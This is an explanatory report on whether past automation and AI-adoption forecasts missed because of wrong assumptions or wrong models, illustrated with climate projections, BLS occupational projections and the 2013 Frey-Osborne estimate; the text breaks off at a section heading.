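# Were past AI adoption forecasts wrong in their models or in their assumptions?

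## How to tell a wrong model from wrong assumptions

Forecasts of automation estimate how much human work machines will take over, how soon, and how that will affect jobs and output. Economists have made them since the 1960s, and consultancies, surveyed experts and firms have since joined in. Over roughly the past decade, most have concerned artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to need human judgement, eyesight or command of language. Enough target dates have passed to check the older forecasts against what happened.

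A forecast can miss because its assumptions are wrong or because its model is wrong. A forecaster may understand how technology changes employment but wrongly assume, for instance, that driverless lorries will be on sale by a certain year. Or the lorries may arrive on time and firms may buy them, but employment changes in a way the forecaster did not expect. A wrong assumption can be corrected without changing the method, whereas a wrong model distorts every later forecast that relies on it, however accurate the assumptions become.

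### From capability to output

Several steps lie between a machine that can do a task and a change in the number of jobs. Take software that reads invoices. Its *capability* is what it can do in a test or trial, such as reading sample invoices as accurately as an accounts clerk, whether or not anyone uses it for work. *Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that a rater judges a technology could do or speed up. If invoices fill 40 percent of a clerk's week, the clerk's exposure might be rated at 40 percent. A firm then weighs the wages it would save against the cost of buying the software, checking for mistakes and rebuilding the accounts system around it. *Adoption* is actual use by firms or workers, measured as a share of firms, workers, tasks or hours.

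The effect on clerks depends on more than adoption. A job is a *task bundle*, a set of tasks that are costly to split between a person and a machine. If the clerk who reads the invoices also calls suppliers about errors, the firm may keep her and give her more suppliers to look after. Firms may also want more invoicing once it is cheaper. Technology's effect on output is usually measured by *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all the labour, machinery and other resources used to produce it.

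Few forecasts cover the whole chain, and many stop early.

| Link | The question it answers | Forecasts that typically stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can a machine do the task at all? | Expert surveys on when AI will match people |
| Exposure | How much of a job could it do or speed up? | The 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk; later scores for language models |
| Cost and adoption | Does it pay, and who really uses it? | Firms' plans for AI use; consultancies' projections of automated hours |
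| Jobs | How many people still do the work? | Projections from the 1960s on; forecasts for drivers and radiologists |
| Output | Does the economy grow faster? | Productivity and growth forecasts since 2023 |

Anyone who reads an exposure figure as a forecast of job loss has skipped cost, adoption and the make-up of the job.

### Inputs, models and the record

An *input assumption* is a quantity that a forecast takes as given, such as the date of a capability, its cost or the adoption rate, and that anyone can look up after the forecast date. The *structural model* is the rule that turns inputs into an outcome, including the relations it holds fixed or leaves out. It can be a crude rule without equations, such as "Every job at high risk will go".

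*Input error* is the part of a forecast's miss that false input assumptions caused. *Model error* is the part that would remain even with the true inputs, so it includes bad luck as well as bad theory. *Measurement error* is a gap between forecast and record that comes from how people counted the outcome. For example, the share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of working hours in which anyone uses it, so an accurate forecast of hours can look badly wrong next to a statistic about firms.

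Some forecasts can't be scored. A *conditional forecast* states what happens if a named condition holds, without claiming that it will hold. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give the example of an airline that projects its earnings for a 2 percent and for a 5 percent rise in travel. Travel then rises by 3 percent. Neither projection was wrong, because neither condition held, and comparing them directly with the actual earnings doesn't test the model. Central banks regularly face the same difficulty, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) treats the conditional nature of their forecasts as one of three main themes in the subject. An unconditional forecast makes a stronger claim, because the forecaster claims that the inputs are right as well as the rule. Forecasts with no date, or with a date still to come, can't be scored either.

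### Splitting a miss in two

Howerton and Lessler work on infectious disease, where modellers project hospital admissions under assumed vaccination rates that can differ from the real ones. They trace the gap between projection and record to two sources: *scenario deviation*, where events differed from the scenario's assumptions, and *model miscalibration*, where the projection would have been off even under the right scenario. These correspond to input error and model error.

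Their formula is short. Write M for the model and W for the world. The forecaster assumed condition *a*, and the condition that came about was *r*. The forecast is then M(*a*), the outcome is W(*r*), and

M(*a*) − W(*r*) = (M(*a*) − W(*a*)) + (W(*a*) − W(*r*))

The bracket containing M compares the model with the world under the same assumed condition, so it isolates model error. The other bracket compares the world under two conditions, so it isolates input error. The difficulty is that nobody ever observes W(*a*), what would have happened if the assumption had come true.

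Suppose a forecaster expects that 60 percent of accounts clerks will work in firms that adopt invoice software, that the software will do 40 percent of a clerk's tasks, and that one job will disappear for every full job's worth of tasks automated, a factor of 1.0. Multiplying the three gives a forecast job loss of 24 percent. When the year arrives, the task share is right, but adoption is 20 percent and the factor is 0.25, because firms mostly used the freed hours for other work. The actual loss is 20 percent × 40 percent × 0.25, or 2 percent, so the forecast was 22 percentage points too high.

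The obvious check is a *rerun with realised inputs*, which means running the old model again with the inputs that occurred. This divides the miss into input error and model error, but the split depends on which is corrected first. Correcting adoption from 60 to 20 percent lowers the forecast from 24 to 8 percent, so 16 points of the 22-point miss are input error and the remaining 6 are model error. Correcting the factor first, with adoption left at 60 percent, lowers the forecast to 6 percent, so 18 points are model error and 4 are input error.

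| Corrected first | Result | Input error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (60% to 20%) | 8% | 16 points | 6 points |
| Jobs lost per automated task (1.0 to 0.25) | 6% | 4 points | 18 points |

The arithmetic in both rows is correct. The two mistakes multiply each other, so 12 of the 22 points exist only because both occurred together, and those 12 are attributed to whichever mistake the analyst corrects first. Howerton and Lessler's formula gives the 18 and 4 because it measures the model's error at the adoption rate the forecaster assumed. They prefer this because people act on the scenarios they are given. A college that cut its bookkeeping courses because it expected 60 percent adoption was relying on a model that would have been 18 points off if adoption had reached 60 percent.

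The rerun is practical because it needs only measured quantities, but it tends to attribute most of the error to the inputs when adoption falls far short of the forecast, as it did here. At 20 percent adoption the old model predicts a loss of only 8 percent, so the model error would be just 8 points even if every clerk had kept a job. A small shortfall does not have this effect. At 50 percent adoption, the same rerun would give 4 points of input error and 15 of model error. The bias matters for automation, where the typical complaint is that the machines came late. Ratios avoid the problem. The forecast was 12 times too high because adoption was 3 times too high and the factor was 4 times too high, and these multiply to 12 in either order. By this measure the model was somewhat worse than the input, the opposite of what the rerun in points suggests.

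In the invented case W(*a*) is easy to compute. For real projections it isn't available, and Howerton and Lessler compare three ways to work without it. The first is to score only the scenarios that came close to reality. The second is to rerun each model at the realised condition, in many places at once, and work out how its errors vary with that condition. The third is to use the differences between places to estimate what would have happened under the assumed condition, and compare the projection with that estimate. They tested all three on simulated epidemics in 50 locations, with projections for 30 and 50 percent vaccination. The first method gave systematically biased results. The second recovered the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and the third in 10 of 20.

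Two features of that experiment limit how far it applies to jobs. It covered 50 places with different vaccination rates, whereas a forecast about automation usually concerns one country and one decade. Every projecting model was also a slightly distorted copy of the true one, and Howerton and Lessler note that none of them lacked a fundamental part of the process. In employment forecasts, a missing part is the main worry. The rerun also depends on someone honest enough to keep hindsight out of the old model.

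Model error and input error can cancel as well as add up. If the forecaster in the invented case instead expects 20 percent adoption and gets 80, with the factor still at 1.0 in the forecast and 0.25 in reality, forecast and outcome are both 8 percent. The formula gives plus 6 points of model error and minus 6 of input error, so the visible miss is zero. Howerton and Lessler therefore propose a "total error", the sum of the two parts with their signs removed, which here is 12 points. Without it, this forecast would look like a success, and the forecaster would reuse the factor of 1.0 next time. Castle and Hendry (2011), in *On not evaluating economic models by forecast outcomes*, make the general point that good and bad models both sometimes forecast well and sometimes badly.

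### The climate precedent

Climate science offers the most thorough test of this kind. A climate model turns *forcing*, the extra heating caused by carbon dioxide and other drivers, into a change in temperature. Future forcing depends on population, policy and technology, which physicists can't be expected to foresee. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, assessed how well projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 had performed. They excluded the 2007 projection from the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it, leaving 17.

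The first test compared projected warming with observed warming from the year of publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection. A projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Of the seven that failed, four projected too much warming and three too little.

Then they removed the effect of differences in forcing. For each projection, and for the real climate, they divided the warming by the change in forcing and scaled the result to the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They compared these ratios instead of rerunning the old models, which is valid as long as temperature responds to forcing in roughly a straight line. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections passed. Five of those had failed the earlier test. Of the three that failed, one had passed the earlier test and two had failed it.

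The best known of the five is the middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 projections, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. It projected about 54 percent too much warming. It also assumed that forcing would rise 27 percent faster than the best estimate of what happened, largely because it overestimated methane and halocarbons (the family of gases that includes the old refrigerants). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about a fifth, which is within the uncertainty in the observations. Some of that excess may not be model error, because the projections use air temperature everywhere, while the observed record combines air temperature over land with water temperature at sea. Hausfather and colleagues put the effect of this mismatch at about 7 percent.

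J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection went the other way. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, writes in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell's model was too sensitive to forcing, but that Mitchell also assumed too little forcing, so the two errors offset each other and the temperature came out about right. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, the projection scores 0.91 on temperature, but 0.41 after accounting for the error in forcing.

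Fourteen out of 17 slightly overstates the models' success, though. The average score across all the projections was 0.69 on both the plain and the corrected test, so the correction changed individual scores without raising the average. Nobody knows past forcing exactly, and more uncertainty about it makes the corrected test easier to pass. The method also breaks down when a scenario differs greatly from what happened. Schmidt concedes that it does not work well for Hansen's lowest scenario, which held forcing roughly constant after 2000.

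The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. did not accept the exercise. In the comments under Schmidt's post, he wrote that the study had confirmed what was long obvious, that "the Hansen forecasts ran hot". He did not fault Hansen over emissions, which he thought nobody could predict. In 2008 he had proposed finding the scenario that came closest to reality and scoring that one. Howerton and Lessler later found in a simulation that this method is biased, because the closest scenario can still be some way off. Pielke is right that the forecast was too warm, but that does not show that the model was too warm.

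### What economists and energy forecasters found

Climate modellers have a large advantage because the physics doesn't change. In forecasts about societies, whether inputs or models cause more error is an old, unsettled question.

The case for blaming a forecast's assumptions goes back at least to the political scientist William Ascher. His *Forecasting* (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology, and found that large errors were common and that accuracy had improved little over the decades. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares dozens of 1970s projections of US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, which was at the very bottom of their range. It also describes an energy study on which analysts at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre, had spent several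 years and millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced the study's results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its key input assumptions, which showed that the elaborate model had added almost nothing. Craig and colleagues conclude that careful data and scenarios matter more than complex programming, and they know of no evidence that complex models forecast better than simple ones.

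Macroeconomists have since tried to measure this. Glas and Heinisch (2021) found that the professional forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey could improve their forecasts considerably by making smaller errors about outside conditions such as oil prices and interest rates. Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025) propose the average squared assumption error as a standard measure.

The economist Ray Fair had already given a fuller list in *Estimating Event Probabilities from Macroeconometric Models Using Stochastic Simulation* (1993). He identifies four main sources of uncertainty in a forecast: random shocks, imprecise estimates of the model's coefficients, the forecasts of outside variables, and the chance that the model has the wrong form. Fair calls the last source much harder to handle than the others. For it, he refers to a method from his earlier paper, *Estimating the Expected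 Predictive Accuracy of Econometric Models*, which was a discussion paper in 1978 and was published in a journal in 1980.

Fair has numbers for the other three. His model of the US economy had 30 estimated equations and took 82 variables from outside. The standard error of its forecast for growth in early 1990 was 1.94 percentage points if those 82 variables were known and 2.84 if they were uncertain. Fair suspected that the second figure was too high, since forecasters know more about things like government policy than his procedure allowed. Wrong inputs therefore add a good deal of error, but they don't explain all of it. Fair also did a rerun with realised inputs, running the model through the 1990 recession with the true values of all 82 variables. It still gave growth of about 1 percent for the last quarter of 1990 and a dip of 0.2 percent for the next quarter, when the economy actually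 shrank by 1.6 and then 2.6 percent. Those gaps are model error by the definitions above, but each is only a little larger than one standard error, so they could be due to chance.

Others trace forecast errors to the relations in the model. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reproduces Michael Clements and David Hendry's list of five sources of forecast error, which begins with structural shifts and misspecified models. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (2016), Castle, Clements and Hendry argue that a misspecified model by itself rarely causes a forecast to fail. They attribute failures instead to *structural breaks*, when relationships that held in the past stop holding. In the University of Oxford's *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors* (2026), economists blame the persistently high productivity forecasts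 of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official UK forecaster, on a model that adapts too slowly to such shifts.

Castle and colleagues use "misspecification" more narrowly than this report uses "model error", so their view that misspecification is relatively harmless doesn't show that model error is too. Under the definition used here, a forecaster who holds a relation fixed while it changes in the world has made a model error, even if an econometrician would call it something else.

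### Where the model ends

All these splits require separating inputs from the model, and where to draw the line is often a matter of taste. Many automation forecasts contain, explicitly or implicitly, a constant which means that people buy no more of a service when machines make it cheaper. One analyst will call this a failed assumption in a sound model, while another will say that a model of employment without demand is a bad model. Howerton and Lessler find the same ambiguity when every scenario uses the same value for vaccine effectiveness. They say it could count as a scenario condition with only one value or as part of the model, and they recommend that modellers decide in advance, so that no one can use the choice afterwards to improve a score.

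A modeller who leaves all the difficult quantities outside the model can blame the inputs for every failure. Fair noticed this problem when comparing economic models, and wrote that the model that takes more of the hard-to-forecast variables as given "has an unfair advantage".

In forecasts of automation, inputs are whatever someone could look up afterwards, and the model consists of the relations that the forecaster fixed or left out. Inputs include the year in which a machine first passed a certain test, its price, and the share of firms that had bought it by a given date. "No new demand" is part of the model, because it fixes how buyers respond to a price. The factor of 1.0 in the clerks' example is also part of the model, even though it is a number. No statistical office publishes the jobs lost per automated task, so an analyst has to infer the factor by comparing employment with and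 without the machines.

Adoption can be an input to a forecast or a result of its model. Some forecasters take the adoption rate from a survey or a guess, which makes it an input. Others derive it from a *diffusion curve*, an S-shaped path determined by a start date, a speed and a ceiling. The start date is still an input, which one can look up. The curve's shape and any rule linking its speed to cost are part of the model, so if they are wrong, the model is wrong.

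The oil shocks are a mixed case under this rule. Forecasters in the 1970s did not foresee how much more efficiently the US economy would use energy in response to the embargoes. The actual price of oil can be looked up afterward, so a wrong oil price is an input error. The forecasts also left out the response to the price, which is a model error. Amory Lovins, whose low-energy scenario was among the few to allow for much greater efficiency, got total energy use for 2000 almost exactly right. But his scenario also had energy use falling at a time when it was rising, no nuclear power, and far more renewables than the country built, so his model has to be judged separately from his total.

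## Automation forecasts from the 1960s to 2000

In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". The magazine *The American Interest* dates the remark to 1956. Either way, the 20 years were up by 1985, when machines still could not do most jobs.

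Simon attached an economic argument to that date, which people who quote the prediction usually omit. He wrote that whatever machines could technically do, people would keep the work in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, meaning the work in which machines outdid them by the least. Machines cost money to build and run, so owners use them where the gain is largest. Simon thought people would keep manual work in rough surroundings, some loosely defined problem-solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. He expected full employment with a different mix of jobs.

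Simon's input assumption, that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, was false. His structural model was comparative advantage, which implies full employment whether or not such machines arrive, so correcting the date barely changes his forecast for jobs. For the same reason, the record can't confirm the model. Americans kept working after 1985, but machines could still do only some of the work.

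Other forecasters of the 1960s expected work to run out. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists, sent President Lyndon Johnson an open letter. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year for three years, and the committee expected it to speed up. The committee blamed machines for unemployment, which had stayed high since the recession of 1958. According to The American Interest, the productivity surge turned out to be smaller than it had looked, and unemployment fell to 3.4 percent as spending on the Vietnam War grew. The committee's assumption about productivity was therefore wrong, and so was its model, because it blamed machines for unemployment caused by a shortage of demand.

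Johnson had set up a national commission on the question, which in 1966 rejected the idea that the economy was about to be transformed. It surveyed the 36 largest industries and judged that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. An appendix to its report contained the first detailed occupational projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's main source of employment data. These projections were far less dramatic than the open letter. BLS expected total employment to grow by 33 percent between 1960 and 1975, and *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) gives the actual growth as 31 percent.

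### Leontief and Duchin's missing workers

Twenty years later, Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin tried to calculate how many fewer workers the whole economy would need because of computers. Leontief had won a Nobel Prize for *input-output analysis*, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of output. An order for cars creates an order for steel, which creates orders for iron ore and coal. The analyst traces these purchases back from a given final demand to find how much each industry must produce. Multiplying that output by the number of workers needed per unit in each occupation gives employment by occupation.

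In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Leontief and Duchin changed the entries in an input-output table to reflect robots, computer-controlled machine tools and office computers spreading at different assumed speeds. They projected that with fast adoption, producing the same goods would take over 11 million fewer workers in 1990 (8.5 percent) and over 20 million fewer in 2000 (11.7 percent) than with 1980 technology.

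Both figures compare two imagined economies rather than forecasting job losses, so the true labour saving can't be looked up. The totals behind them can be compared with the record. If 20 million workers are 11.7 percent of the total, the economy with old technology needed about 170 million workers and the automated one about 150 million. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (2003), by the BLS economists Andrew Alpert and Jill Auyer, puts the actual number of jobs in 2000 at 143.8 million. This lower number doesn't show that automation saved more labour than Leontief and Duchin expected, because their totals depend heavily on how many goods people buy, which they supplied as an input.

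The mix of occupations is a better test, because an error in the forecast level of demand affects it less. In the fast scenario, clerical workers fall from 17.8 percent of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4 percent in 2000. The BLS group for administrative support, which includes clerical work, had 17.8 percent of all jobs in 2000, down from 18.7 percent in 1988. Professionals rise from 15.6 to nearly 20 percent in the scenario, and the BLS groups for professionals and technicians together reached 17.8 percent. The categories do not match exactly, but the clerical gap is much too wide to be explained by that mismatch.

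Between 1988 and 2000, the number of typists and word processors fell from 985,000 to 482,000. Over the same period, the number of adjustment clerks, who deal with customers' complaints and billing problems, rose from 231,000 to 505,000, and the number of bill and account collectors rose from 149,000 to 330,000. A forecast that assumed computers would reduce all types of office work would have missed this growth, even if it had predicted the spread of computers exactly.

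### How the Bureau projects an occupation

BLS builds its projections on a rule of accounting. Nearly every job belongs to an industry, so the number of people in an occupation is

jobs in occupation = sum over all industries of (industry employment × occupation's share of that industry's jobs)

If hospitals employ 4 million people and two in every thousand are occupational therapists, hospitals employ 8,000 occupational therapists. Adding those who work in other industries or for themselves gives the total. BLS calls these occupational shares *staffing patterns*.

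BLS projects the two factors by different methods. For industry employment, it uses a chain of models that starts with Census Bureau population projections, estimates how many people will want work, and projects the size of the economy. It then uses an input-output table to trace demand back to each industry's output, and divides that output by projected output per worker. For staffing patterns, analysts extended past trends and then adjusted them by judgement, occupation by occupation, for new technology and changes in business practice. Most of what BLS believed about automation within an industry went into those adjustments.

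*Bureau of Labor Statistics Employment Projections* (1985), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested how much five factors affected the bureau's projections for 1995: the level of gross national product, the distribution of demand, productivity, purchases between industries, and staffing patterns. In the simulations, the projected level of gross national product affected employment more than any other factor. The order of the other four varied greatly by industry and occupation.

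GAO's exercise measured how much a projection depended on each number, not how wrong each number was. A projection's error depends on both, so BLS had to wait for the target year to find out which numbers had caused the error.

### Replacing one part at a time

Alpert and Auyer compared the projections that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made in 1988 for 2000 with actual employment. BLS had expected employment to rise 15.3 percent, from 118.1 million to 136.2 million jobs. It rose 21.7 percent, so the projection was 7.6 million jobs, or 5.3 percent, too low. BLS got the direction of change right for eight of nine broad groups of occupations. The exception was agriculture, where a change in job definitions accounted for the growth.

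Individual occupations were much harder to forecast. Across the 338 that Alpert and Auyer could compare, the gap between projected and actual jobs averaged 23.2 percent of actual jobs. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, report an average error of 45.2 percent for the same occupations. Alpert and Auyer's figure must be the right one, since the errors they list for each occupation cannot average more than about 28 percent. Forecasts were more accurate for large occupations, and Stekler and Thomas find an average error of 15.0 percent when occupations are weighted by size.

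To trace the errors, Alpert and Auyer recalculated the projection for every occupation twice, once with the projected staffing patterns and actual industry totals, and once with the projected industry totals and actual staffing patterns. This is close to the rerun with realised inputs, except that each calculation corrects only one of the two factors being multiplied.

| Error per occupation, averaged over 338 | |
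|---|---|
| Original projection | 23.2% |
| With true industry totals | 22.6% |
| With true staffing patterns | 9.3% |

Perfect knowledge of staffing patterns would have removed more than half of the average error, while perfect knowledge of every industry's size would have barely reduced it. Staffing patterns were the main source of error in 54 percent of occupations and industry totals in 21 percent, and the two were about equal in the rest. Because the government reclassified occupations in 2000, Alpert and Auyer treated the 1998 staffing patterns as the true ones and applied them to the industry totals for 2000.

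*Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997) had earlier used the same method on the projections made in 1984 for 1995, and found an average error of about 24 percent over 348 occupations. Staffing patterns were again the larger source of error, but by a smaller margin when occupations were weighted by employment. The weighted error was 7.7 percent when actual industry totals replaced the projected ones, and 5.6 percent when actual staffing patterns did.

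Single occupations show the mechanism better than the averages. The table gives jobs in thousands, from Alpert and Auyer.

| Occupation | 1988 | Projected for 2000 | Actual 2000 | Error | Error with true industry totals | Error with true staffing patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational therapists | 33 | 48 | 72 | 32.7% | 30.6% | 3.3% |
| Garment sewing machine operators | 620 | 531 | 297 | 79.2% | 14.3% | 56.6% |
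| Typists and word processors | 985 | 924 | 482 | 91.7% | 129.2% | 12.4% |
| Travel agents | 142 | 219 | 133 | 64.2% | 66.6% | 0.4% |
| Hand packers and packagers | 635 | 560 | 1,019 | 45.1% | 41.8% | 8.8% |
| Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 83 | 108 | 100 | 8.3% | 59.9% | 30.9% |

BLS foresaw that occupational therapists would be among the fastest-growing occupations, but it projected growth of 49 percent and their employment grew by 121 percent. Correcting the industry totals leaves the error near 31 percent, while correcting the staffing patterns cuts it to 3 percent. The parts of health care where therapists work were about as large as BLS expected, but they employed many more therapists. BLS had expected health providers to contain costs by moving work from doctors to less expensive staff, but it underestimated how much work they would move.

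Garment sewing machine operators are the opposite case. BLS expected the clothing industry to shrink by 1.5 percent a year, but it shrank by 6 percent a year. The projected industry total was 57 percent too high and the projected staffing pattern 14 percent too high. These errors multiply, so the projection for operators was 79 percent too high. With the true industry total, the error would have been 14 percent. BLS had named the right causes (production moving abroad, cheap imports and labour-saving machinery) but underestimated their combined effect.

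The BLS projection for pilots was off by only 8 percent because two large errors nearly cancelled. BLS had given pilots far too large a share of the jobs in the industries that employ them, and had greatly underestimated the size of those industries. Correcting either error alone makes the projection much worse.

### Technology, underestimated and overestimated

Analysts could predict the direction of a change correctly and still badly misjudge its size, as BLS did with typists. In 1984 BLS knew that word processors would reduce the need for typists, but it assumed that so many offices already had them that the decline would not accelerate. It projected 954,000 typists for 1995, and Fullerton and colleagues count 662,000. In the next evaluation, BLS had projected a fall of 6 percent by 2000, but the actual fall was 51 percent. Using the actual industry totals makes that projection less accurate,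 because the industries that employed typists grew faster than BLS had expected. The projection for secretaries was as poor. BLS expected an increase of 385,000, excluding legal and medical secretaries, but the number fell by 59,000 as managers took over their own typing and filing and each secretary worked for several managers.

In 1988, BLS projected that employment of travel agents would grow 54 percent, but it fell 6 percent. BLS correctly expected business travel and incomes to rise, but its projection was wrong because it did not anticipate that customers would book their own trips online.

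Alpert and Auyer conclude that BLS overestimated the effects of automation on factory labour and underestimated them in the office. BLS expected automation in factories and warehouses to limit growth in the number of operators, fabricators and labourers to 1 percent, but the number grew by 14 percent. It expected the number of hand packers to fall by 12 percent, but it rose by 60 percent. It also expected bar code readers to limit the growth of cashiers to 13 percent, but their number grew by 42 percent, adding more jobs than any other occupation.

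So BLS did not consistently overestimate or underestimate the strength of technology, but it did consistently underestimate how much occupations would grow or shrink. Of the 106 occupations that shrank between 1988 and 2000, it had projected a decline for only 32. It had projected growth of more than 30 percent for about an eighth of occupations, but nearly a third grew that fast. Part of the cause was an internal guideline that translated analysts' opinions into numbers. For the 2000 projections, a change of 5 to 9 percent in an occupation's share of an industry counted as "small", and a change of 20 percent or more as "significant". An analyst who thought that computers would transform typing had no higher category to choose. BLS widened the bands in the early 1990s, until "very large" meant 50 percent or more.

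The bands mattered because analysts applied their knowledge through the staffing patterns. Stekler and Thomas measured the share of jobs that would have to move to another occupation for the projected mix in 2000 to match the actual one. It was 7.6 percent for the BLS projections and 8.4 percent for a forecast based on the assumption that no occupation's share of jobs would change after 1988, so years of work on the effects of technology had produced an improvement of less than one percentage point. For broad groups of occupations, BLS had an average error of 5.9 percent, against 13.8 percent for a simple extrapolation of past growth. For industries, BLS did about as well as a similar extrapolation, picking 12 of the 20 fastest-growing industries while the extrapolation picked 13.

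Rosenthal, who ran the BLS projections office, compared four rounds of detailed projections, with target years from 1975 to 1995, and found average errors of 20.8, 22.4, 21.1 and 24.0 percent. The last round covered many more occupations, so the slight increase in error may mean little. But accuracy did not improve over those decades, even though BLS acquired better surveys and computers and moved from simple trend lines to a linked set of models. Craig and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about complex models of energy demand.

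### Inputs or model?

The two reruns separate errors in industry totals from errors in staffing patterns, which BLS multiplied together. They do not separate input error from model error, because BLS projected both, and each projection contains outside assumptions as well as rules.

Industry totals are more plausibly inputs, because several large misses came from numbers that BLS took from elsewhere or could not have been expected to foresee. The Census Bureau underestimated the growth of the school-age population, so BLS projected too few teachers. The Department of Education expected college enrolment to fall, so BLS projected that the number of college teachers would fall 14 percent by 1995. It rose 12 percent because colleges recruited older students. In 1984 BLS also assumed that the defence build-up would continue, but the Soviet Union broke up, and by 1995 the aerospace industry had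 far fewer workers than projected. By the test used here, these are all input errors, because anyone can now look up the actual population, enrolment and defence budget.

Other parts of the industry totals come from rules, such as the relation between output and employment. Arthur Andreassen of BLS found that the projection for 2000 had put gross domestic product too low, but an error in that relation offset the mistake. Errors offset each other even more clearly in the labour force projection. BLS projected 141.1 million workers for 2000, and the actual number was 140.9 million. When Stekler and Thomas reran the projection with the true population, they got 144.7 million. The Census Bureau's population projection had been too low, which hid BLS's overestimate of how many people would want to work. Stekler and Thomas's rule is that forecasters should be neither blamed for outside errors nor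 credited when those errors hide their own.

Staffing patterns belong mostly to the model rather than to its assumptions. Statisticians can measure them afterwards, but BLS did not take them from an outside source. Its analysts derived them from their beliefs about how new machines would change an occupation, and those beliefs are the rule that links technology to jobs. The clearest case is computer programmers, where BLS predicted the technology correctly but greatly overestimated its effect on employment. In 1984 it expected computers to become cheaper, more versatile and easier to use. It concluded that every industry would need many more programmers, and projected 782,000 for 1995. The actual number was 559,000, because those same improvements let users and other specialists do work that had needed a programmer.

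The 1988 projection for travel agents is harder to classify, but it is best counted as a model error because the model had no input for the arrival of online booking. Its inputs were travel and income, which both turned out as expected, so correcting them would not have fixed the forecast. The arrival date would have been an assumption only if the model had included online booking.

The evidence is not enough to tell whether BLS's forecasts for packers and cashiers were wrong because of their inputs or their model. The machines may have come later or cost more than BLS assumed, which would be an input error. Or firms may have installed them and still needed more people because they were shipping and selling more goods, which would be a model error. Alpert and Auyer write only that BLS overestimated the impact of automation, which is consistent with both explanations. Choosing between them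 would require knowing how many packing lines and checkouts had the new equipment in 2000, but the evaluation compared only projected and actual employment.

Some forecast errors came from changes in how workers were counted, not from the models or their assumptions. BLS projected that the number of electrical and electronics engineers would rise from 439,000 to 615,000, but the recorded number fell to 369,000, an error of 67 percent. Part of the gap arose because the survey began counting computer engineers as a separate occupation in 1989.

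## Occupations at risk: the 47 percent estimate of 2013 and its successors

BLS started from employment trends and asked its analysts how much new machines would change them. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, left out the trends and asked only which jobs machines could do. *The Future of Employment* put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". By 2019 other researchers had applied their risk scores for occupations to Germany, Japan, South Africa and dozens of other countries.

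### From 70 labels to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne took their job descriptions from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation, and matched them to 2010 employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations with about 138 million jobs. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task lists of 70 occupations and labeled each one 1 for automatable or 0 for not. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, though they allowed for employers simplifying some of the work first. Thirty-seven occupations got a 1, including accountants, taxi drivers, cashiers and insurance underwriters. Surgeons, lawyers, waiters and plumbers were among the 33 that got a 0.

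To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne named three *bottlenecks*, abilities that they expected machines to lack for a decade or two. O\*NET rates occupations on many scales, and they picked nine to stand for the bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | O\*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
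| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

They then trained a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f* for how automatable it is and converts the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.85 gives 0.7, and a score of 2.2 gives 0.9. The classifier, a *Gaussian process*, estimates *f* for a new occupation from the labelled occupations with similar ratings. It measures the similarity of two occupations as e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between their ratings on the nine variables and ℓ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. An occupation whose near neighbours are all labelled 1 gets a high *f*. An occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled ones gets an *f* near 0, so its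 probability is near one half.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and predicted the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the pair correctly about 89 percent of the time, against 83 percent for a simpler linear model. The labels therefore follow a pattern in the O\*NET ratings, but the test can't show that they are true, because it checks the predictions only against the labellers' own opinions.

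In the last step, Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. This put 47 percent of employment, about 65 million jobs, in the high group, 19 percent in the middle and 33 percent in the low group.

This calculation does not involve dates. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the highest going first, but a probability of 0.95 only means that an occupation closely resembles those labelled 1. The "decade or two" is a separate judgement.

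### Labels and cut-off

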